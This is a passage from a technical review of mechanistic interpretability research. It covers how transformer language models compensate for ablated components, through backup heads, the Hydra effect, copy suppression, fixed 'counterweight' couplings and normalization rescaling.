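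*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment in a setting where the intact logit difference is 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowers it by 0.28, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise protects the answer, *Conditional Co-Ablation* also freezes the backup heads at their outputs from the intact network, which lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had added, perhaps because other parts of the network, such as the negative name movers, respond to the backup heads in turn.

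Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which is the pattern of an OR gate. Testing these heads one at a time would underestimate the importance of both, because other heads compensate when the name movers are removed, and the backup heads add little while the name movers are working.

### Two kinds of backup head

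The name "backup" suggests that all eight heads do more once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring each head's effect on the logit difference with the name movers intact and with them ablated. The table combines their results for seven of the heads with Wang and colleagues' descriptions.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact network | Change in effect when the name movers are ablated |
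|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | Much like a name mover | At most 0.02 in either direction |
| 10.6 | Much like a name mover | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.07 |
| 11.2 | Copies mainly the subject | +0.60 (from −0.36 to 0.24) |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, so "weaker name movers" describes them better than "backups". Wang and colleagues labeled them backups because they selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much the ablation had increased it.

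Head 9.0 could not have responded, because two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one, so it never reads their output. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 read the output of the two name movers in layer 9, so the result is informative for them.

This is compatible with the tripled direct contribution that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports, because that figure is a sum over all eight heads, and some of them do respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured total effects, and a head's total effect can stay the same when its direct contribution grows, if later heads offset the growth.

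Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 come close to role invariance with respect to the name movers, while 10.2 and 11.2 clearly lack it. Yet all four heads that resemble name movers have a negative interaction with the rest of the network. Three of them do not respond to changes in the name movers, so their interaction must come mainly from other components.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They tested a different task, factual recall, using 1,209 prompts like "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They ablated whole attention or MLP layers rather than single heads, replacing a layer's output at the last position of the prompt with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

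McGrath et al. (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures were only weakly related.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but they note that the replacement in a language model is usually incomplete. Many late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's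 top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers to get the total compensation on each prompt, and compared it with the ablated layer's direct effect. The two were most closely related at attention layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how well the direct effect predicts the compensation, not how much of the lost score is restored. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by about 0.6.

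The mix of responses also depends on which layer is ablated. Later attention layers provide much of the compensation when the ablated layer is early, but at layer 23 almost all of it comes from MLP layers that suppress the output less than before. So the 92% is poor evidence for the Hydra effect in the narrow sense of a later attention layer contributing more.

### A toy equation for two kinds of compensation

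McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how an ablation can leave the output unchanged. Let *u* be the input, let a component write *x* = *u*, and let the output be

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

where *f* is the response of everything downstream. They ask which functions *f* would keep *y* the same when an experimenter sets *x* to 0, and give two:

erasure: *f*(*x*, *u*) = −*x*
self-repair: *f*(*x*, *u*) = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *u* otherwise

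With *u* = 1, they give these values:

| | *f*, intact | *y*, intact | *f*, with *x* = 0 | *y*, with *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases, the ablation has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0, so comparing the two effects cannot distinguish erasure from self-repair. Examining the intact network can, because under erasure something already cancels the component's contribution there, whereas under self-repair the downstream part is inactive until the ablation.

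In either case, the ablation does not change the function *f*. Self-repair also needs *u*, which reaches the downstream part along a path that bypasses the component.

The self-repair function is also all-or-nothing. If an experimenter lowered *x* from 1 to 0.5, *f* would jump to 1 and *y* would rise to 1.5. The rule *r* = 1 − *c* from the earlier example, written here as *f* = *u* − *x* with *u* = 1, would instead keep *y* at 1 for every value of *x*. Both rules give the same result when *x* is set to 0, so full ablation cannot show which one a network follows.

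### Single heads on ordinary text

Both early studies used narrow tasks and changed the model substantially, by ablating a group of heads or an entire layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, most of them on a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text.

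They define the self-repair of a head on a given token as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else responded, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A value of 0.5 would mean complete repair, and 0.6 would mean the logit rose by 0.1 after the ablation.

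In the terms of the previous section, this is the total effect minus the direct effect, or *Y*(*z*′, *M*(*z*′)) − *Y*(*z*′, *M*(*z*)). It measures how much the response of later parts changes the output when the head has been removed. The indirect effect measures how much the same response changes the output with the head still in place. The two can differ if the head and the later parts interact.

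Self-repair was common among heads in later layers of every model family tested. Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which it had its largest direct effect, because most heads matter for only a few tokens. Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which only the final normalization can explain because no attention or MLP layer comes after them.

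The repair was usually partial. In Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of this effect was a poor predictor of how the logit changed after ablation. On some tokens, later components overcompensated and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% repair for all late heads, fits the data. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues found is an average for the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt, so it would be a poor guide to the effect of ablating a particular head.

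This measure relies on direct effects, so it does not show whether another component can replace the information that a head supplies to later heads. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later attention layer replaces only the lost score or also the features that the ablated layer would have provided.

### Compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how compensation changes with model size in six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. On IOI prompts, they zero-ablated the heads that contributed most to the right name until they had removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the logit difference. They then repeated the ablation while fixing the outputs of the heads that had compensated most to their values in the intact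 network. In the table, a negative fall means the logit difference rose.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
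| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

The three smaller models slightly overcompensated, while the three larger ones repaired less than half of the damage. Part of the difference comes from heads that normally suppress the score of the name the model is about to predict. Smaller models have more of this suppression, so they gain more when it weakens. The other attention heads also restored less in large models, compensating for about 80% of the remaining loss in the 410M model but only about 9% in the 12B model.

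The larger models still have backup heads. Freezing them in the 12B model caused a further drop of 0.30, although the attention heads' combined response had added only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the response is spread over more heads, some of which cancel one another's effects. They froze one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. They have not yet tested whether this cancellation explains the trend.

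The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models, but all of these results concern the IOI task. Size is not the only factor, because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32%. The two studies differ in the task, the type of ablation and the parts ablated, so the gap has several possible explanations. Neither study is a sound basis for estimating how much a current frontier model would compensate.

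### Why networks compensate

It is not obvious why training would produce this behaviour. McGrath and colleagues point out that no one ablates a model in ordinary use, so parameters that protect it against ablation appear to be wasted.

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too heavily on any of them. But the Chinchilla model still compensated, even though it was trained without dropout or any similar technique. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it may strengthen it in models trained that way.

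McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training creates a "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally break components, a network whose later layers can take over will lose less performance, and training may favour such networks. They present this as a conjecture, and none of these studies tests it. It seems to predict backups for the most widely used components, but Rushing and Nanda have the impression, from evidence they call anecdotal, that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired.

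Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines a draft of the final answer in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied, and several later heads can copy it. The earliest of these heads copies the name and writes a signal that the task is complete, so the others do little. If an experimenter ablates that head, the stream contains the copy signal but no completion signal, so a later head copies the name.

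Some of their experiments support this. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. On general text, these heads sometimes copy names even in an intact model. Rushing and Nanda also tested how heads respond when their own output is added to the stream they read. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium contributed less as more of its output was added, as one would expect if it responds to a signal that its task has already been performed. But other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict. The hypothesis also fits poorly with specialized components such as the S-inhibition heads, whose task few layers seem able to perform.

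Compensation may be just a by-product of ablation. Ablating a head can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, and training does not determine how it should behave there. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair had a purpose, but changed their minds about part of it when they found that the final normalization contributes to it. That contribution comes from rescaling and needs no backup mechanism.

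This does not easily explain all of the compensation. Head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from similar prompts, a milder disturbance than setting them to zero. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they left the heads running but stored their weights at low precision. In Pythia-410M, ten heads damaged this way lost 1.70 of their direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

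*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because ablating them harms task performance and changes the output about as much as ablating the name movers does. Removing those sets did not single out the known backup heads, so the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the ablation disturbs the network.

Compensation could still be a side effect of the network's ordinary operation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the units that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated component's signal, and that ablation merely releases this opposition.

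## Erasure, and whether compensation is present before ablation

Ablating a component can lower a logit by less than the component's direct effect even if no other component takes over its role. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component, P, adds *x* to a token's logit, and a later component, N, reads P's output and subtracts 0.7*x*, leaving a net increase of 0.3*x*. If an experimenter removes P, N writes nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. P's direct effect was *x*, so the formula from the previous section gives self-repair of −0.3*x* − (−*x*) = 0.7*x*. This self-repair comes entirely from N no longer subtracting 0.7*x*.

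Erasure is this kind of writing against an earlier component's output, and anti-erasure is the loss of erasure when the earlier component is removed. By definition, erasure requires N to depend on P. If P and N both read a third component instead, and N ignores P, their contributions in the intact network can still be *x* and −0.7*x*. But when P is removed, N still subtracts 0.7*x*, so the logit falls by the full *x* and there is no self-repair. The experimenter therefore has to intervene on P to establish erasure, because a negative contribution in the intact network is not enough.

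### Where erasure occurs

The late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues found suppressing the model's top answer fit this definition, since they suppressed it less after an ablation. The contributions of the MLP layers shrank, but their pattern across layers kept nearly the same shape. McGrath and colleagues also describe the effects as approximately linear, which would be expected if each layer subtracted a fixed fraction of its input.

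Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to single neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact network and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so no single neuron has the stable role of erasing that head's effect.

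A layer can also oppose an earlier layer's outputs fairly indiscriminately. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) measured this between adjacent layers. In the six models with the most cancellation, the later layer's output opposed a randomly drawn output of the earlier layer 0.95 to 1.01 times as much as it opposed the earlier layer's output for the same token. (These figures exclude each layer's average output and five unusually large dimensions of the residual stream.) Such damping still makes an ablation less damaging, but it is weak evidence that the later layer corrects mistakes in what the earlier one wrote.

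### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of erasure is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found that it does much the same thing on ordinary text. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, the head lowers that token's score. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

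Two tests used only the weights. In the first, McDougall and colleagues simulated full attention to one token at a time. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. In the second, they simulated a prediction of one token at a time, and the head attended most strongly to the predicted token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, which lowers the score of a strongly predicted token that already appears in the text. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

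The head's contribution depends heavily on other components, because it has little to suppress unless an earlier component has predicted a repeat. The rule it follows is much more stable. When a name mover is ablated, the head still lowers the score of a token that earlier components predict, but its effect on the logit difference is no longer −1.25.

When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Backup heads also compensated, but in a different way:

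| Head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After their ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its score | Attends less, so lowers the score less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary", whose score it could raise | Attends more, so raises the score more |

The signal that the backup heads respond to is still unclear. Removing the "Mary" direction from what they read from the name movers had little effect on most of them.

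Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in Pythia-410M. As they removed ten name-copying heads one at a time, suppression fell almost to zero while the backup heads' net contribution grew. They then left the copying heads running and removed their direct output only from the input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads' contribution to the right name still rose, but the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests that suppression depends on the copying heads' direct output, whereas the backup heads' increase requires some further change in the network.

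### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, a component that appears to compensate for an ablated one already had a fixed coupling to it, and that copy suppression is one example. Full ablation cannot distinguish such a component from one that switches on only after the ablation, so they varied the strength of the earlier signal in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiment on instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to judge whether a factual statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. For each model, they analyzed 478 to 598 pairs that it had judged correctly, and they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for much of the verdict. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement removed 53%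 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

The dose measures how much of the core's signal remains. It is +1 when a core neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value on the partner statement, and 0 halfway between. If *m* is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one, setting the neuron to *v* gives

dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Suppose a core neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so *m* is 3.

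| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zero ablation, in the last row, reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal from either. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose two values are close together. For one pair it reached 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation with a balanced set of statements gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability.

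This may explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed when they ablated heads on ordinary text, since the same procedure gives a different dose on each prompt. But the dose is harder to determine there, because most ordinary text has no natural partner with the opposite answer.

### The affine law

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues hold the core at that dose and replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core is at the same dose. The resulting fall in the correct answer's margin is the unit's contribution, *E*. A positive *E* means that the unit supports the verdict. Their law is

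*E* = own + γ × dose

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer has an own value of −0.404 on true statements and a γ of −0.399. The table compares the line with the measurements.

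| Dose | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin by about 0.8. The line predicts that at dose 0, where the core's signal is removed, the neuron still lowers the margin, but only by 0.4. Its change in contribution therefore adds 0.4 to the margin. The neuron raises the margin only once the core carries roughly the opposite signal. This is common, as 32 of the 53 coupled units whose contribution changes sign somewhere on the scale do so only beyond −1.

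Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of a core, mostly neurons but also some smaller parts of attention heads and MLP layers. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. This test shows that a coupling exists but not that it is linear.

To test for linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, allowing a different constant for true and false statements, and then measured the contributions at +½ and −½, which the fits had not used. The lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. A slightly curved line did better, so the relation is not exactly linear, but the curvature barely changes the estimate of γ. Beyond −1, most responses flatten out, as in the table, and only 10 of the 68 units stay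 on their lines.

Units whose input weights align more closely with the vector that the core writes tend to have a stronger coupling γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment does not distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates with a unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with γ, so Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that it isolates the coupling. The base models, before instruction tuning, show the same responses. Changes in the final normalization explain at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

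These results come from one task, measured at one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so we cannot infer from the ratio of 52 to 16 how common counterweights are among a model's other units. The chosen units also account for little of the behaviour. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, they restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention had destroyed. This evidence is far too limited to support the claim that self-repair has one explanation.

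### The law in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a useful second test because other researchers had already identified its heads. Ahmad and colleagues treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so a change to the core can affect them. Seven of these follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7 has the strongest coupling, with a γ of −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

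Heads 10.1 and 10.6 have slopes indistinguishable from zero. For 10.1, this agrees with the previous section's finding that the head's effect hardly changes when the name movers are removed.

The contribution of the remaining head, 11.10, the other negative name mover, fell and then rose as the dose went down, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variance. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 reads much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was free to change. When they controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, the line explained 97% of the variance, and γ went from −0.07 to −0.27.

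### What a fixed coupling means for modularity

If the law holds, a unit's contribution changes with the core in a fixed way, so the relation between them is invariant in Woodward's sense. Someone who knows the Mistral neuron's two constants can then predict its contribution at untried doses, at least between +1 and −1.

However, it is not role invariance, because a unit that computes its own output has role invariance with respect to the core only if γ is zero. Role invariance therefore fails for all 68 couplings. The Mistral neuron's contribution changes by 0.8 between the two ends of the range.

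Because the weights are frozen, some fixed function must connect the core to every later unit, and γ describes its slope. The law restates this dependence, but it also shows that two or three numbers describe the function well, which was not guaranteed given the many nonlinear steps between the core and those units. An explanation that gives a unit's role as "−0.4, minus 0.4 times the dose" is nearly as simple as one that gives a single number, and it holds over a much wider range of interventions.

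Modularity also requires γ to stay the same when someone changes a third component. Head 11.10 is a counterexample, since its γ nearly quadrupled when 10.7 was fixed so that it could no longer respond. A slope measured this way combines every route from the core to the unit, like the 7 in *Z* = 7*X*. For the other heads, fixing 10.7 multiplied the slope by between 0.73 and 1.08, so most of the couplings in this circuit were fairly stable under that change.

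Results from the models with two core neurons agree with this. At low doses, changing both neurons together moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when an experimenter changes only one. The law therefore supports a limited form of modularity, in which the coupling between the core and a later unit survives changes to the core's signal but may not survive changes to whatever lies between them.

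### Standing coupling or recruitment

*Conditional Co-Ablation* treats backups as dormant and shows that information about each unit separately in the intact network can fail to distinguish backups from irrelevant components. Ahmad and colleagues instead write that ablation releases a coupling "rather than recruiting one".

The two views conflict less than this suggests, because one component can fit both. The component *r* = 1 − *c* from earlier is an example, if *c* = 1 is a dose of +1 and *c* = 0 is a dose of 0. In the intact network *r* contributes nothing, so it looks dormant, and testing *r* alone would not distinguish it from an irrelevant component. But *r* also follows the affine law exactly, with an own value of 1 and a γ of −1, so it is a counterweight. Changing *c* slightly would reveal the coupling, but that is information about the pair of components rather than about *r* alone.

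A counterweight can also support the answer. One unit in Mistral has an own value of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it supports the verdict in the intact model and supports it a little more when the core's signal is gone. In the IOI circuit, the negative heads stop suppressing a name and the backup heads start copying it, but both have negative slopes, so the sign of γ does not distinguish these mechanisms.

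The views do differ about a component that does not respond to small changes in the core but switches on after a larger one. Suppose the dose falls from +1 to +0.9. A unit with a γ of −1 should contribute 0.1 more. A unit with a threshold should not respond until the signal has weakened far enough, and should then respond sharply. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a compensator that has almost no coupling in the intact model but activates under ablation would refute their conjecture, and they say that their results do not rule one out in other settings.

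Their smallest step, from +1 to +½, already removes half of the signal, so finer steps near +1 would make a better test. The best units to test are those that *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks highly, because it selects units by how much their importance grows after an ablation and does not require a readable vocabulary. In the IOI circuit, the evidence so far favours a standing coupling. Seven of the ten heads respond linearly, two barely respond, and the remaining one responds linearly once head 10.7 is controlled for.

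## Normalization layers as a coupling between all components

Rushing and Nanda found that when an experimenter ablates a head and freezes every later head and MLP layer so that they cannot compensate, the logit still recovers part of its drop if the normalization steps are not frozen too. These steps rescale the residual stream to a standard size before any component uses it. GPT-2 small has 25 of them, one before each of its 12 attention layers, one before each of its 12 MLP layers and one before the unembedding.

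### Dividing by the size of the whole stream

GPT-2 uses a form of normalization called LayerNorm. Let *x* be the residual stream at one position, and μ the average of the numbers in it. Then

σ = √(average of (*x*ᵢ − μ)²)
LayerNorm(*x*) = γ × (*x* − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned and apply to each number separately. Llama and the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied use RMSNorm, which leaves out μ and β:

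σ = √(average of *x*ᵢ²)
RMSNorm(*x*) = γ × *x*/σ

Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can merge μ, γ and β into the weights of neighbouring layers. Both versions then just divide the stream by σ, which is the only nonlinear step.

Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, 7 and 1, and a token's logit equals the first number after normalization. RMSNorm divides both numbers by σ = √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the logit is 7/5 = 1.4. If another component adds 16 to the second number, σ rises to √((49 + 289)/2) = 13 and the logit falls to 7/13 ≈ 0.54. The component left the first number unchanged but cut its contribution to the logit by more than half. In the same way, every component's effect on the logits depends on the size of the sum of all the other components' outputs at that position.

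### How a smaller scale raises a logit

Rushing and Nanda work out the consequences for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in these models, so only the final normalization comes after such a head. Let *r* be the final state of the stream and *L* the correct token's vector in the unembedding. The scale is *S* before the ablation and *S*′ after it, and the ablation changes the head's output by *h*. The two logits are

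before: *r*·*L* / *S*
after: (*r* + *h*)·*L* / *S*′

By the first equation, *r*·*L* is *S* times the original logit. Similarly, *h*·*L* is *S* times the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. Substituting both into the second equation and subtracting the original logit gives

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 4 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the scale stayed at 10, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.50. If the scale falls to 9.8, *S*/*S*′ is 1.0204, and the logit changes by 0.082 − 0.510 = −0.43. The difference of 0.07 is self-repair, even though no other component has changed its output.

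The amount repaired depends on what the other components contribute, because normalization magnifies everything left in the stream, not just what would offset the loss of this head. If the original logit were 10, the same change of scale would repair 0.19 of the lost 0.50. If it were −4, the logit would fall by 0.59, more than the 0.50 the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda expect the scale to fall because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components promote the same token. Removing the output then makes the stream shorter, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. They chose head 11.2 of Pythia-160M because it shows the effect well, and tested it on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under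 mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. For one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

### Three estimates of normalization's share

Rushing and Nanda estimated the final normalization's share of self-repair across many heads. They took each head's self-repair, subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest to the normalization. On average, the normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

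They rightly call this figure directional rather than precise. The share on a single token could be extreme, so they capped each token's share between 0% and 100% before averaging. If normalization offset 60% of the lost effect on one token and increased the loss by 60% on another, the average would be zero without the cap and 30% with it. At one point they also describe the reported 30% as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect. For a head with a direct effect of 1, of which 0.6 is repaired, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.18.

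Ahmad and colleagues found a much lower figure, attributing at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution to the final normalization. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't change a contribution's sign. But the three neurons they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, all went from opposing the model's verdict to supporting it. On true statements, the Qwen neuron's contribution went from −2.86 to +4.08 at a dose of −7, the strongest reversal of the core's signal that they tried. The stream had grown, so the final normalization multiplied contributions by 0.89. That alone would have moved the neuron's contribution from −2.86 to about −2.55, a shift equal to 4.5% of the actual change. At a dose of −1, rescaling accounted for at most 0.6%.

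*Conditional Co-Ablation* directly tested how normalization affects backup heads in GPT-2 small. It ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were ablated, and a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. Fixing every normalization scale at its value in the intact network during the ablations raised this figure to 98.3%. The backup heads kept about 81% of their growth in importance, while the other heads' average growth fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore made heads in general look more important after the ablation, and removing this effect made the real backups easier to identify.

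| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues | *Conditional Co-Ablation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Resample ablation of one head | Reversing the signal of one or two neurons | Zero ablation of three heads |
| Task | Ordinary text | True or false statements | IOI |
| Measure | Share of the ablated head's direct effect | Share of the change in a later neuron's contribution | Backup heads' growth in importance |
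| Part due to normalization | Around 30% | At most 4.5% | About 19% |

The three results are compatible, partly because each is a share of a different quantity. In the earlier example, the fall in scale from 10 to 9.8 raises everything left in the stream by 2%, which adds 0.07 to the logit, or 14% of what the ablated head contributed. But the same 2% changes a later neuron's contribution only from −0.5 to −0.51. If that contribution also changes by 0.4 for other reasons, rescaling explains very little of the neuron's response.

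The type of intervention matters too. Suppose the stream has length 5, with a part of length 3 along the direction a neuron writes in and a part of length 4 perpendicular to it. Deleting the first part shortens the stream to 4. Reversing it leaves the length at 5, and reversing it with greater strength makes the stream longer. Ahmad and colleagues recognize this and keep a frozen-scale control for any version of their experiment that deletes a signal. Their 4.5% is therefore not an upper limit for ordinary ablation.

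The choice of cases probably widens the gap. Rushing and Nanda used tokens that the ablated head strongly promoted. Other components probably promoted these tokens too, so a large logit remained for normalization to magnify. Ahmad and colleagues checked neurons with large responses, which make any effect of rescaling look small by comparison. Normalization can hide a fair amount of the damage from an ablation, but it does not explain why particular heads and neurons change what they contribute.

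### Freezing the scale

Researchers often hold the normalization scale at its value in the intact run. Direct effects are then additive, and removing the head in the example lowers the logit by exactly 0.50. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the scale during ablations, or at least avoiding zero ablation. But the frozen network no longer shows what the actual model would output after the ablation.

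Freezing the normalization scale can substantially change a head's measured direct effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed each head's direct effect in GPT-2 small twice, once with the final scale frozen and once with the scale recalculated after subtracting the head's output. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. (In the example above, it would be 0.07 out of 0.43, or about 17%.) Both calculations hold later heads and MLP layers fixed, so "direct effect" is ambiguous unless one specifies whether the scale is also held fixed. Subtracting a head's whole output is a form of zero ablation, so the difference may be smaller for milder replacements.

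One can also treat normalization as locally linear, using its slope at the current state of the stream. This accounts for the change in scale, but it is accurate only for small changes. In the example with two numbers, adding 16 to the second lowers the logit by 0.86, but the slope predicts a drop of 0.45.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patching experiments at once, and researchers had suspected that normalization caused much of its error. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, using versions of GPT-2 small with and without normalization. Removing normalization did not make the estimates more accurate, so the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

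### Networks without normalization

A more drastic remedy is to replace σ with a constant for all prompts, which turns normalization into a linear step. This differs from freezing the scale at its recorded value on each prompt, which leaves the intact network's output unchanged. When Heimersheim replaced every scale in GPT-2 small with an average at once, the model broke permanently. Replacing them one at a time, with some further training after each step, worked. The final model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.)

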